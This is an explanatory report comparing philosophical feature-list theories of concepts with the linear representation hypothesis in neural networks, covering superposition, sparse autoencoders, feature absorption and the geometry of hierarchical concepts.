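# Feature-List Theories of Concepts and the Linear Feature Hypothesis

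## Two meanings of "feature": lists of attributes and directions in a network

A feature-list theory of concepts holds that a concept, such as "bird", consists of a list of properties: has wings, has feathers, lays eggs. Psychologists and philosophers have argued over such theories since the 1960s and have raised many objections, many of which psychologists have tested in experiments. The linear representation hypothesis (LRH), a younger idea, concerns artificial neural networks. It holds that a network's internal state, a long list of numbers, is the sum of a few components from a very large set, and that each component stands for one property of the input, such as "mentions a cat" or "is in French". Much of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, now assumes the LRH. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted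 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them published that year.

Both groups of researchers call their basic unit a "feature". Some of the old objections to feature lists also apply to the network hypothesis, but others are aimed at assumptions that aren't part of it. The shared word makes the two kinds of objection easy to confuse, so this report uses separate terms. An *attribute* is a property on a psychologist's list, such as "has wings". A *feature* is a property that a network supposedly encodes as a direction in the space of its internal states, and that is present to some degree on each input.

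### Four accounts of concepts

In the classical theory, a concept is a definition that lists attributes that every member must have and that together are enough for membership. For *bachelor*, these are "unmarried", "adult" and "man". Under this theory, a person who lacks any of them is not a bachelor, and all bachelors are equally good examples of the concept.

The prototype account grew out of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work in the early 1970s. On this account, a concept summarises what members of a category tend to be like. Each attribute has a weight, none is required, and an animal counts as a bird if its weighted score is high enough. Membership can therefore vary by degree, which fits people's judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

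Exemplar theorists propose that people store memories of individual sparrows, robins and ostriches instead of a summary, and sort a new animal by its similarity to those memories.

On the theory-based account, a concept gets its content from beliefs about why a category's members are the way they are. Someone with the concept of a bird knows that birds have wings and fly, and also that they use their wings to fly.

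The classical account describes a concept by a list of required attributes, and the prototype account by a list of weighted ones. Exemplar theorists don't use a list for the category as a whole, though their formal models usually still describe each remembered case by its attributes. Defenders of the theory-based account agree that people know the attributes but deny that a list could include everything else people know about a concept.

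### The hypothesis as a formula

A language model works through a text in layers. At each layer, and at each position in the text, its state is an *activation vector*, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. According to the LRH, every such vector x has the form

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a vector, and each dᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of feature i. Both are the same for all inputs. The number fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current input, and nearly all of the fᵢ are zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, leave out b and allow no negative strengths. Their example is a newspaper headline about Djokovic beating Nadal for the Wimbledon title. Its active (nonzero) features might include tennis, Djokovic, Nadal, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory.

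"Linear" has two meanings here. The first is that each feature occupies a single line in the space. The second is that features combine by addition and scaling, so a text with two features gets the sum of what each contributes, and a feature twice as strong contributes twice as much. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that researchers have not settled which of these the hypothesis asserts. One can be true without the other. For instance, a network could record a map coordinate along a single line, although doubling a coordinate does not give more of anything. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the LRH as several claims under one name. The formula above expresses both meanings.

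The linear feature hypothesis does not require the network's computation to be linear. Networks apply nonlinear functions between layers, which makes it somewhat surprising for activations to add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on an image network in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave it a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both, and the first two activation vectors added up to something close to the third. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result. Over ten further examples, the match was well above a baseline in the network's activations but no better than the baseline in the raw pixels. Ten pairs of objects side by side are an easy case, but the pixel comparison shows that the effect comes from the network and not from the pictures.

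### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two numbers in which to store three features: "mentions a cat", "is a question" and "is in French". If the three directions are evenly spread, they are 120 degrees apart, with cat at (1, 0), question at (−0.5, 0.87) and French at (−0.5, −0.87). Let b be zero. The simplest way to read off a feature is to multiply the activation vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and add the products. A perfect reading would return the feature's true strength.

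| Features present | Activation vector | Cat reading | Question reading | French reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat at 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cat at 1, question at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| cat at 1, question at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| all three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the text mentions a cat and nothing else, the readings for question and French are still −0.5. This effect of one feature on the measurement of another is called *interference*. When only one feature is present, a rule that turns negative readings into zero removes the interference. When cat and question are both at full strength, each reduces the other's reading to half. If cat is at full strength but question is only at 0.4, the reading for question is negative, and the rule sets it to zero even though the feature is present. If all three features are at full strength, they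 cancel, and the vector is the same as for a text with none of them.

No better choice of weights would help. The three directions add up to zero, so any weighted sum that gives zero for question and French also gives zero for cat. The weak question feature can still be recovered from the vector if at most two features are ever present, and never at negative strength. In that case, (0.8, 0.35) can only have come from cat and question, since it points between those two directions. Solving two equations in two unknowns then gives their exact strengths, 1 and 0.4. This procedure is not a weighted sum, because it has to work out which pair of features is present before it can compute their strengths.

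### Superposition, and reading features back out

Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. A network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. (In an older sense, which Klindt and colleagues trace to Paul Smolensky in 1990, the word means only that the vector for a combination is the sum of the vectors for its parts.) Two dimensions leave little room for extra directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but when n is large it has room for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles, and these interfere with one another only slightly.

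*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that earlier work had often treated as one. A network *represents* features linearly if its activation vectors are sums of feature directions. The features are linearly *readable* (the paper's term is "accessible") if, for each feature, some weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the feature's strength to within a small error. The toy network above represents its three features linearly, but none is linearly readable.

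Suppose a network has m features, of which at most k are present at once, with strengths no larger than 1. If their directions are drawn at random in about log m / μ² dimensions, every pair will overlap by less than μ, so the features present will disturb any one reading by less than kμ in total. Keeping this disturbance under a tolerated error ε means setting μ to ε/k, which requires about k² log m / ε² dimensions. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is the main theoretical support for superposition. Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement does much better, because linear reading always needs at least on the order of (k² / log k) × log(m/k) dimensions.

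Nonlinear reading needs far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, a classical method from signal processing, recovers all the strengths exactly from about k log(m/k) dimensions by finding the strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the vector. For a million features (m) with 100 present at once (k), and leaving out constant factors, k log(m/k) is about 920, while k² log m is about 138,000.

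The gap matters because the next layer of a network starts from weighted sums of the vector's entries. Cutting off negative readings, as in the toy example, does not close the gap. Garg and colleagues proved that adding an offset and this kind of cut-off leaves the growth rate essentially unchanged. The gap also matters for the old objections, because several of them concern what a weighted sum of attributes can and cannot do. Those objections are relevant to readability but not to linear representation.

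They also show that the direction a feature adds to the vector need not be the best direction for reading it. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" are similar. A probe for "cat" (a set of weights for reading that feature) can still work perfectly if it is at right angles to the "happy" direction. Even very similar directions are therefore only weak evidence that two features interfere with each other.

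The mathematics of superposition is more certain than the claim that real models store their features this way. The usual evidence for the claim is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that such neurons can also occur in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

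### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the directions of a trained network in advance. The standard tool for finding candidates is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a very large set. Those units are *latents*. The encoder computes, for each latent i, a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries plus an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. That gives a strength zᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

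x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

which is the LRH formula again, with learned directions and strengths. Training adjusts all the weights to make two quantities small together: the squared distance between x and x̂, and a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. It also invites a cheat, since an SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which lowers the penalty without switching anything off. For that reason researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

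The penalty also lowers the strengths of latents that should be fully on. A popular alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind with between 512 and 131,072 latents on vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers, and kept between 32 and 128 latents per text. Anthropic's SAEs for its Claude 3 Sonnet model had up to 34 million latents.

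People or other language models label what a latent responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most. A latent is not necessarily a feature, because SAE training returns latents whether or not the LRH is true of the network, and two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different sets of latents. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a good SAE shows that there is a sparse set of directions that rebuilds the vectors well. It is a much stronger claim that these directions are the one true set of the network's concepts. The encoder also adds an assumption that is not in the formula, because it reads each latent with a weighted sum and a cut-off. An SAE can therefore miss features that a network represents linearly but that no weighted sum can read.

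### Weak and strong versions

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes two versions of the LRH. On the *weak* version, networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. On the *strong* version, they represent all or the vast majority that way. Smith thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one speculative, and he warned against sliding from the first to the second. A long catalogue of directions shows that networks use directions, but not that they use nothing else. For example, a network might follow a rule without having a direction for that rule anywhere.

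One well-made counterexample counts against the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several, including days of the week, which lie on a circle instead of along a line. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose, sensibly, that every claim of linearity should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Sweeping statements that the LRH is true or false are hard to assess because they leave out these details.

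Smith separates both versions from what he calls the *monosemanticity assumption*, that each direction stands for one thing, which a human can interpret in isolation. A network could satisfy the strong LRH and violate this assumption. His example is a counter inside a loop. It plays a simple part in a program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and anyone who looked only at the inputs that raise it would struggle to say what it is. If the strong LRH and monosemanticity both hold, a large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the network. Some proposals for checking the safety of AI models by going through all their features depend on both.

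Smith later judged that the strong view had been extremely widespread when he wrote the essay and had since lost much of its following. He also thought he had been too timid, and that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". He was assessing his own forecast, however, and the strong view still has defenders. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues adopted it as their starting postulate, assuming that the formula holds exactly for every input. They derive predictions about SAEs from it and find that several hold for two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They assume that features are directions but do not require that humans can interpret each one. Smith called this version more defensible, though he remained sceptical of it.

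### Two readings of "king"

The formula leaves open which properties get a direction. On the *composition view*, the concept "king" is a sum of several features, perhaps royal, male and adult. On the *one-direction view*, it is a single feature with no parts.

The composition view goes back to a finding about word vectors from 2013: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". If words are sums of features, this is just what should happen:

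(royal + male + adult) − (male + adult) + (female + adult) = royal + female + adult

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives the general form, in which a representation is a sparse weighted sum of attribute vectors drawn from a single set shared by all inputs. In real word vectors, the cancellation works for some relations between words but fails for many others. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one test of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger and more varied test.

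Support for the one-direction view comes from SAEs. Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up steered the model's answers towards the bridge. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that many latents may correspond to whole concepts, such as Rwanda, while others may correspond to entire propositions or to nothing a human would recognise. If the concept "king" has such a direction, it contributes one term to the sum that makes up the activation vector at the word "king". Other terms reflect other facts about the word, such as that it is an English noun and perhaps that it occurs in a text about chess.

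The composition view closely resembles the attribute list. The one-direction view looks more like the atomism of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that most concepts expressed by a single word have no parts. An objection to one view may not apply to the other at all.

Counting latents does not settle which reading is right. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. An SAE with more latents than it needs may learn nine, one for each combination, and "red circle" will look like a concept without parts. An SAE with too few latents can also combine separate concepts in one latent. Peng and colleagues found a latent in a small SAE that responded to both mathematical transformations and the *Transformers* films, while a larger SAE had a separate latent for each.

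They also argue that efficient coding favours representing the parts separately. Suppose someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word shortens descriptions until a tree appears without a sidewalk. Describing that tree takes two words, "sidewalktree" and a newly invented "nosidewalk", instead of one, and the vocabulary is now as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk". Peng and colleagues prove that if the features occur in rich enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many terms.

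But this argument does not establish how finely a network will divide concepts. It applies to tree and sidewalk because each often occurs without the other. Male and adult always accompany "king", although they also occur without it. The largest SAE in the same study has latents for food, potatoes and hash browns, and the narrower ones tend to be active together with the broader ones. Potatoes have their own direction and also come with the direction for food, which partly fits both readings. The answer probably varies from concept to concept, so an objection needs to be checked against each view.

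### When an objection carries over

An objection to attribute lists reaches neural networks only through a premise that the LRH shares. That gives a test with three parts:

1. Which premise does the objection attack?
2. Does the LRH rely on that premise, and if so, on the composition view, the one-direction view or both?
3. Has anyone measured the matter in a network?

The strength of the hypothesis matters for the second question. The complaint that a list of a bird's attributes omits the fact that the wings explain the flying is an objection to the premise that the list is the whole concept. The strong LRH contains something like that premise, but the weak LRH does not, because it leaves room for knowledge stored in some other format.

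Answering the third question requires care about what a measurement shows. Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation, when a feature becomes linearly readable at some point in the network, from its *use*, when later computation depends on it. A probe tests only formation. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with refusal, in which a chat model declines harmful requests. If a probe predicts from the activation vectors whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the computation that produces it may happen in an earlier layer. If changing the vectors changes how often the model refuses, the intervention has a real effect on the prompts tested. That result does not establish that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold on new kinds of prompts.

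## Definitions: concepts as sets of necessary features

In the classical theory, the attributes on a concept's list are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for membership. Part of the theory's appeal was its economy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the same list explains how people learn a concept (they put its attributes together), how they classify things (they check for each attribute) and what the concept refers to (whatever has all the attributes). A chain of definitions has to end, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) points out, so some concepts must be primitive, meaning that people grasp them without a definition.

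The best-known attempt to define words systematically in this way is Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor's 1963 paper *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*. They gave "bachelor" four senses, each a list of features: a man who has never married, a young knight who serves under another knight's banner, someone with a first university degree, and a young male fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. Katz and Fodor called features that recur throughout the vocabulary, such as "human" and "male", *semantic markers*. They put the rest of a sense, such as "has never married", in a *distinguisher*, which the theory did not analyse further.

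A definition is easy to write as a sum. Let aᵢ be 1 if a thing has attribute i and 0 if it doesn't. A concept with n required attributes applies when

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≥ n

To be a bachelor in the ordinary sense, a person must score 3, with one point each for "unmarried", "adult" and "man". A married man scores 2, and so does an unmarried woman.

A network with a feature for each attribute could apply this definition with a single unit like those in an SAE's encoder. The unit would add the three readings, subtract 2, and replace a negative result with zero, giving 1 for a bachelor and 0 for everyone else. The arithmetic of definitions is therefore no problem for the LRH. Longer definitions do need more accurate readings, because a case that lacks one attribute always falls short by 1, while the errors in n readings can add up. Each reading should be accurate to within about 1/(2n). Finding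 such a unit wouldn't show whether "bachelor" has parts, because it would be one latent with one direction however it was computed.

### The case against definitions

Ludwig Wittgenstein's objection uses the example of games. If "game" has a definition, all games share the attributes on its list, but some games have no winner, some have no opponent and some need no skill. Wittgenstein concluded that only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances, connect them. The philosopher Bernard Suits later defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which makes Wittgenstein's example less secure. The LRH is compatible with both views. Its formula describes the vector for one input at a time, and the vectors for chess, patience and football need not share any active feature. On the one-direction view they might share a "game" feature, but that feature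 need not have a definition.

Fodor helped build the definitional theory and later became its most persistent critic. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Grindrod (2026) sets out four of Fodor's arguments and asks whether they also work against the idea that language models build word meanings out of features. He calls this idea the feature composition view, shortened in this report to the composition view.

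One of the four comes from W. V. O. Quine. All bachelors are unmarried, and all bachelors weigh less than an elephant. A definitional theory needs "unmarried" to be part of the meaning of "bachelor" and the weight limit to be only a fact about bachelors. In 1951 Quine argued that nobody could explain this difference, between *analytic* and *synthetic* truths, without circular reasoning. If he was right, there is no principled way to decide which features belong on a concept's list. Grindrod defends the composition view by replying that Quine's conclusion denies that something exists, which is hard to prove. Noam Chomsky held that whether analytic truths exist is an empirical question, and features found in language models might provide the evidence to settle it.

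The features a model learns for a concept seem unlikely to be only the necessary ones. A model trained on text will have learned that bachelors are unmarried, but also that they live in small flats and eat takeaways. The LRH formula does not distinguish the features that define a concept from those merely associated with it. The composition view does not need this distinction, because it is only a claim about what a vector is made of.

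Fodor also complained that the search for definitions had produced few successes beyond "bachelor" and "vixen". Even "bachelor" is doubtful, since the Pope is an unmarried adult man and few people would call him a bachelor. Psychologists have also not found the simpler concepts that definitions are supposed to be made of. If "bachelor" contained "unmarried", one might expect children to master "unmarried" first, but there is little sign that they do.

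Grindrod suggests that definitions may have failed because earlier theorists asked only whether a part was present or absent. If features contribute to a meaning by degrees, the meaning might have a decomposition that nobody could have written as a list of yes-or-no conditions. This argument works, but it supports decomposition rather than definition, because a feature present at 0.3 is not a necessary condition for anything. His reply about psychology is weaker. He argues that features a model learns from huge amounts of real language use are their own kind of evidence, though someone would eventually have to reconcile them with the lack of support elsewhere. These features may be good evidence about models, but they can't show how a child's concepts are put together.

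Fodor's remaining argument is the *residuum problem*:

1. Anything red is coloured.
2. A definitional theory explains this by making "coloured" a part of "red". The rest of the meaning, whatever separates red from other colours, is the residuum.
3. If a set of parts makes up a meaning, the same set with one part taken away should also be a possible meaning.
4. The residuum of "red" should therefore be a possible meaning. But it seems that nothing could have it without being coloured.
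5. If having the residuum already guarantees being red, "coloured" adds nothing, and there was no reason to call it a part.

"Bachelor" passes this test because removing "man" leaves "unmarried adult", which is a possible meaning. "Red" fails because removing "colored" leaves something that, in Fodor's words, "doesn't seem to be a possible meaning".

Grindrod thinks degrees make the problem worse, because one must also ask what it would mean for "king" to have half its usual amount of "royal". He leaves the question open. It looks manageable, though the original problem about "red" is harder. A feature's strength could measure how much royalty matters to the text at hand, which does come in degrees, rather than how true something is of the king.

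### What the latents look like

An SAE rebuilds a vector by adding up latents, but Grindrod argues that this does not make the latents parts of a word's meaning. He imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of A4 and cutting each sheet into ten equal columns. Many columns would be duplicates, and one column would help to rebuild many different words. Those words would have something in common, but only in how they look on the page. In the same way, a set of latents could rebuild the vector for "king" without being parts of what "king" means. The analogy establishes this point, but it is less fair to SAEs in general, as Grindrod acknowledges, because people can interpret many latents and nobody could interpret the columns. Turning a latent up can also steer what a model writes about.

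Grindrod next inspected the latents active on the word "growing" in a passage near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself growing grim about the mouth. He chose this word because only four latents from a one-layer model are noticeably active on it, which gives the composition view its best chance. One latent responds to forms of "grow" and is active at 45% of its maximum strength. The other three are active at 8% to 15% of theirs, and respond to "-ing" endings, to first-person passages about the passage of time, and to verbs that go with parts of the body. Together, the four latents describe the word's role in the sentence fairly well, but they don't break "grow" into anything simpler, because the "grow" latent carries most of the meaning.

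He also drew 25 latents at random from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Their labels included salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, the keyword "namespace" in computer code, and aviation regulations. Few of these look like components of other meanings. Grindrod doubts that bigger SAEs will do better, because an SAE with tens of millions of latents has more latents than the language has words, so nothing forces it to find a small basic vocabulary.

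Twenty-five latents is a small sample from SAEs with about 16,000 each, and "male" and "adult" could easily be among the rest. Another language model also wrote the labels, and Grindrod found one of the labels for "growing" misleading after reading the texts behind it. Still, the sampled latents do not closely resemble Katz and Fodor's markers.

### Atomism and its cost

Grindrod concludes that the way researchers build SAEs suggests atomism more than decomposition. Fodor had also moved toward atomism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he came to hold that concepts such as "dog" get their content from their relations to things in the environment, not from containing other concepts such as "animal". His atomism is the philosophical form of the one-direction view, although the LRH does not cover where a feature's content comes from. Atomism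 avoids the residuum problem because a concept without parts has none to remove.

A known problem with atomism is that it leaves inferences between concepts unexplained. Anyone who learns that Rex is a dog can conclude that Rex is an animal. The classical theory explains this easily, because "animal" is on the list for "dog". If the two concepts are separate atoms, the link between them has to be an extra piece of knowledge, and it is unclear why it should be so much firmer than the link between "dog" and "postman". Grindrod sees the same gap in SAEs, which yield what he calls a "flat dictionary" of labelled directions, with little information about how they are related.

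He extends the holism he defended in earlier work, on which a word's meaning depends on how similar it is to other words, rather than settling for atomism. He proposes treating latents as further units in the same web of similarities. This requires the features to be countable, but between any two directions in a continuous space there is a third. He replies that nobody should expect a meaning halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That is plausible for this pair, but he concedes that some meanings, such as "tall", do look continuous. Holism alone also doesn't account for inference, because similarity is symmetric and the inference from "dog" to "animal" holds in only one direction.

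### Is "mammal" minus "animal" a meaning?

Directions could explain such inferences if the direction for a kind had a fixed relation to the directions for its subkinds. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for this relation at the end of a language model, where the model compares its last activation vector with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. They asked what properties a vector for "animal" must have if adding it to the activation vector makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In particular, adding it must not make mammal words more likely relative to bird words.

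They proved that if such vectors exist, every animal word has the same reading along the "animal" vector and every other word has a reading of zero. This result fits the classical view of concepts, because it makes a cat exactly as much of an animal as a dog. They expect real models only to approximate it. They also proved that the vector for a child category, such as "mammal", is the vector for its parent category, "animal", plus a difference vector at right angles to the parent's vector.

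For a two-dimensional example, let "animal" be (1, 0), "mammal" (1, 1) and "bird" (1, −1). Every mammal word is at the "mammal" vector, every bird word is at the "bird" vector, and all other words are at (0, 0).

| Position | Animal reading | Mammal reading | Bird reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal words (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| bird words (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| other words (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "mammal" minus "animal" (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

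The inference from "mammal" to "animal" now follows automatically, because the "mammal" vector has the full animal reading of 1. The reverse inference correctly fails, because the "animal" vector has a mammal reading of 1, which is half the full value.

The bottom row is the residuum. It contains whatever separates mammals from other animals, without the animal part, and its mammal reading is half of the full value. A word's mammal reading must be either full or zero, so no word can have that position. The same is true for any parent and child, which is consistent with Fodor's view. The direction is still meaningful, because among animals it separates mammals from birds. Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers should look for features such as "mammal minus animal". The vectors for "mammal" and "animal" are so similar that an SAE may have difficulty separating them, while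 the differences are cleanly separated and, in their view, just as interpretable.

So the difference is a residuum, but this isn't a problem for the LRH, which requires the residuum only to be a direction. Step 3 of Fodor's argument requires it to be a possible meaning. Step 5 is also unpersuasive here. A reading of the difference does pick out mammals without the animal part, but the animal part still lets the network apply what it has learned about animals in general to mammals. The objection does count against combining the composition view with the assumption that a person can interpret each direction in isolation, because "mammal minus animal" makes sense only to someone who already has "animal" in mind.

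Real models have at least part of this structure. Park and colleagues tested Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that sorts English words into kinds and subkinds. For each of 593 noun categories, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and checked it on the other 30%. The held-out words had readings close to the full value, and random words had readings close to zero. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out readings also fell to about zero. In another test, adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" raised the model's scores for animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average and shifted the balance between mammals and reptiles by only 0.06, though individual pairs of words varied by about 1.2.

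The right angles are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* ran the original code on categories that should not show the pattern. Words for joy had readings near zero along the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative readings. Categories made of random objects gave similar results, and so did word vectors from an untrained model. One reason is that the method first rescales the space in a way that pushes word vectors towards right angles. For example, a vocabulary might have six letters whose vectors are all at right angles in six dimensions after rescaling. If an invented category "blegg" contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a, then the length prescribed by Park and colleagues' definition makes the vector for "blegg" the average of a, b and c. The vector for "lant" minus the vector for "blegg"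 is then exactly at right angles to the vector for "blegg", although neither word means anything.

The published version of the original paper has a partial answer. When Park and colleagues estimated parent and child from the same words, shuffled vectors also produced right angles, much as the critics would predict. When they drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, the right angles remained in the real data but disappeared in the shuffled data. This control checks whether a category's vector carries over to words not used to estimate it. The held-out readings are therefore the main finding, and the right angles largely follow from them.

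The geometry doesn't require special machinery for kinds and subkinds either. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the fact that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and derives a layout in which one major direction separates animals from plants and lesser ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. This layout appears in Gemma 2B and also in word2vec, a much simpler model that learns only which words occur near each other. The result bears on Quine's objection because the geometry that takes a model from "bird" to "animal" comes from the same kind of statistics as any other association, so it doesn't distinguish the associations that are true by definition from the rest.

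These results all concern single words at the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models (2026)* extends the search to earlier layers and to names of more than one word, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player.

### Feature absorption

SAEs can misrepresent hierarchies of this kind. Suppose one latent responds to women's names and another to the name Lily. Every "Lily" should activate both. But an SAE can activate one fewer latent by turning the general one into "women's names except Lily" and encoding the missing part in the Lily latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this *feature absorption*. Its main example is a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on the word "short".

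The sparsity penalty causes the S latent to stay silent on "short". Let "starts with S" and "short" be two directions of length 1 at right angles, and let the vector for the word "short" be their sum. If each direction has its own latent, rebuilding that vector takes two latents whose strengths add up to 2. A single latent that points halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The encoder can keep the S latent silent on "short" by subtracting the reading for "short" from the reading for "starts with S", which is still a weighted sum.

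Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate on inputs that contained the specific one.

They found the same thing in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent responds to most words that begin with S but not to "short", which activates its own latent instead. The "short" latent's component in the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but made little difference once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component. They found absorption in every SAE they tested,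 including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

Grindrod sees absorption as a reason to doubt that sparsity leads to basic meanings. He is right, but absorption also weakens his case for atomism. The four artificial features were separate parts that added together, yet the SAE still produced a latent that looked like an indivisible "short". So one might find a long list of specific, atomic-looking latents even if the composition view were true.

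An SAE can also go wrong in the opposite direction and drop the children. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for this case, in which apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared direction for fruit. Suppose that k children are present, that each is the parent's direction plus a residual of size α, and that every active latent costs λ. Using the parent alone saves k − 1 latents and leaves a squared error of kα², so it is cheaper when

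λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The residual is Fodor's residuum, and the smaller it is, the sooner discarding it becomes worthwhile. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small model, the distances between parent and child directions followed the predicted order fairly closely at layer 6 (partial correlation of −0.68) and very closely at layer 11 (−0.93).

*Matryoshka SAEs* are designed to reduce absorption by arranging latents in nested groups. During training, the first group has to reconstruct the vector alone, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the full set. A latent for "women's names except Lily" in the first group increases the reconstruction error for Lily, because that group has no separate Lily latent when it works alone. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)*, a Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption on artificial data where an ordinary SAE of the same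 size did not. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)*, the method substantially reduces absorption on Gemma-2-2B, but it takes more computation and does not guarantee that two training runs will find the same general latents.

General latents need not be basic meanings, though. Grindrod looked at 25 Matryoshka latents, five from each of five groups. The most general group included forms of "to be" and mathematical notation, but also error handling in just-in-time compilation, a technique for running computer programs. The most specific group included the word "the". A latent belongs in the most general group if it helps rebuild many vectors, which has little to do with defining words.

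### Definitions made of latents

A set of latents might work as a definition even if no single latent looks like part of one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested this with *formal concept analysis*, a branch of mathematics that groups objects by the properties they share. They treat a concept as a set of examples and find the latents that are active on every example. They then collect every input on which all of those latents are active. This collection is the concept's *description*.

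By construction, each latent found in the first step is necessary. If the description contains the original examples and nothing else, the latents are jointly sufficient as well, and the concept has a classical definition in terms of latents. There are several ways to fall short:

- Two concepts are *merged* if they have the same description.
- A concept is a *parent* if its description also contains the whole of another concept. It is a *child* if it lies inside another concept's description and its own contains no other concept.
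- A description is *empty* if no latent is active on every example.

If Wittgenstein's point held for latents, "game" would have an empty description. That would not mean that the SAE has no information about the concept, because a latent is removed from a concept's list if it fails to activate on even one case, as with "Lily".

Zhang and colleagues first trained SAEs on 12 overlapping clusters of points in a plane. When only about two latents were active per point, ordinary SAEs merged 59% of the clusters, and SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active merged 76%. With about 64 active, 75% of the clusters in ordinary SAEs and 73% in the fixed-number SAEs had descriptions that contained no other whole cluster. Researchers want sparsity because it makes single latents easier to interpret, but it can leave too few active latents to define a concept jointly.

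Parents and children also appeared, although the data had no built-in hierarchy. The descriptions of inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the descriptions of outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours, apparently because of the shape of the regions in which latents are active. The researchers picked the best-fitting set of latents for each cluster, then labelled that set with the cluster it matched best. The label was wrong at least 80% of the time for parents and less than 5% of the time for children. A hierarchy among latents is therefore not enough to show a hierarchy of meanings.

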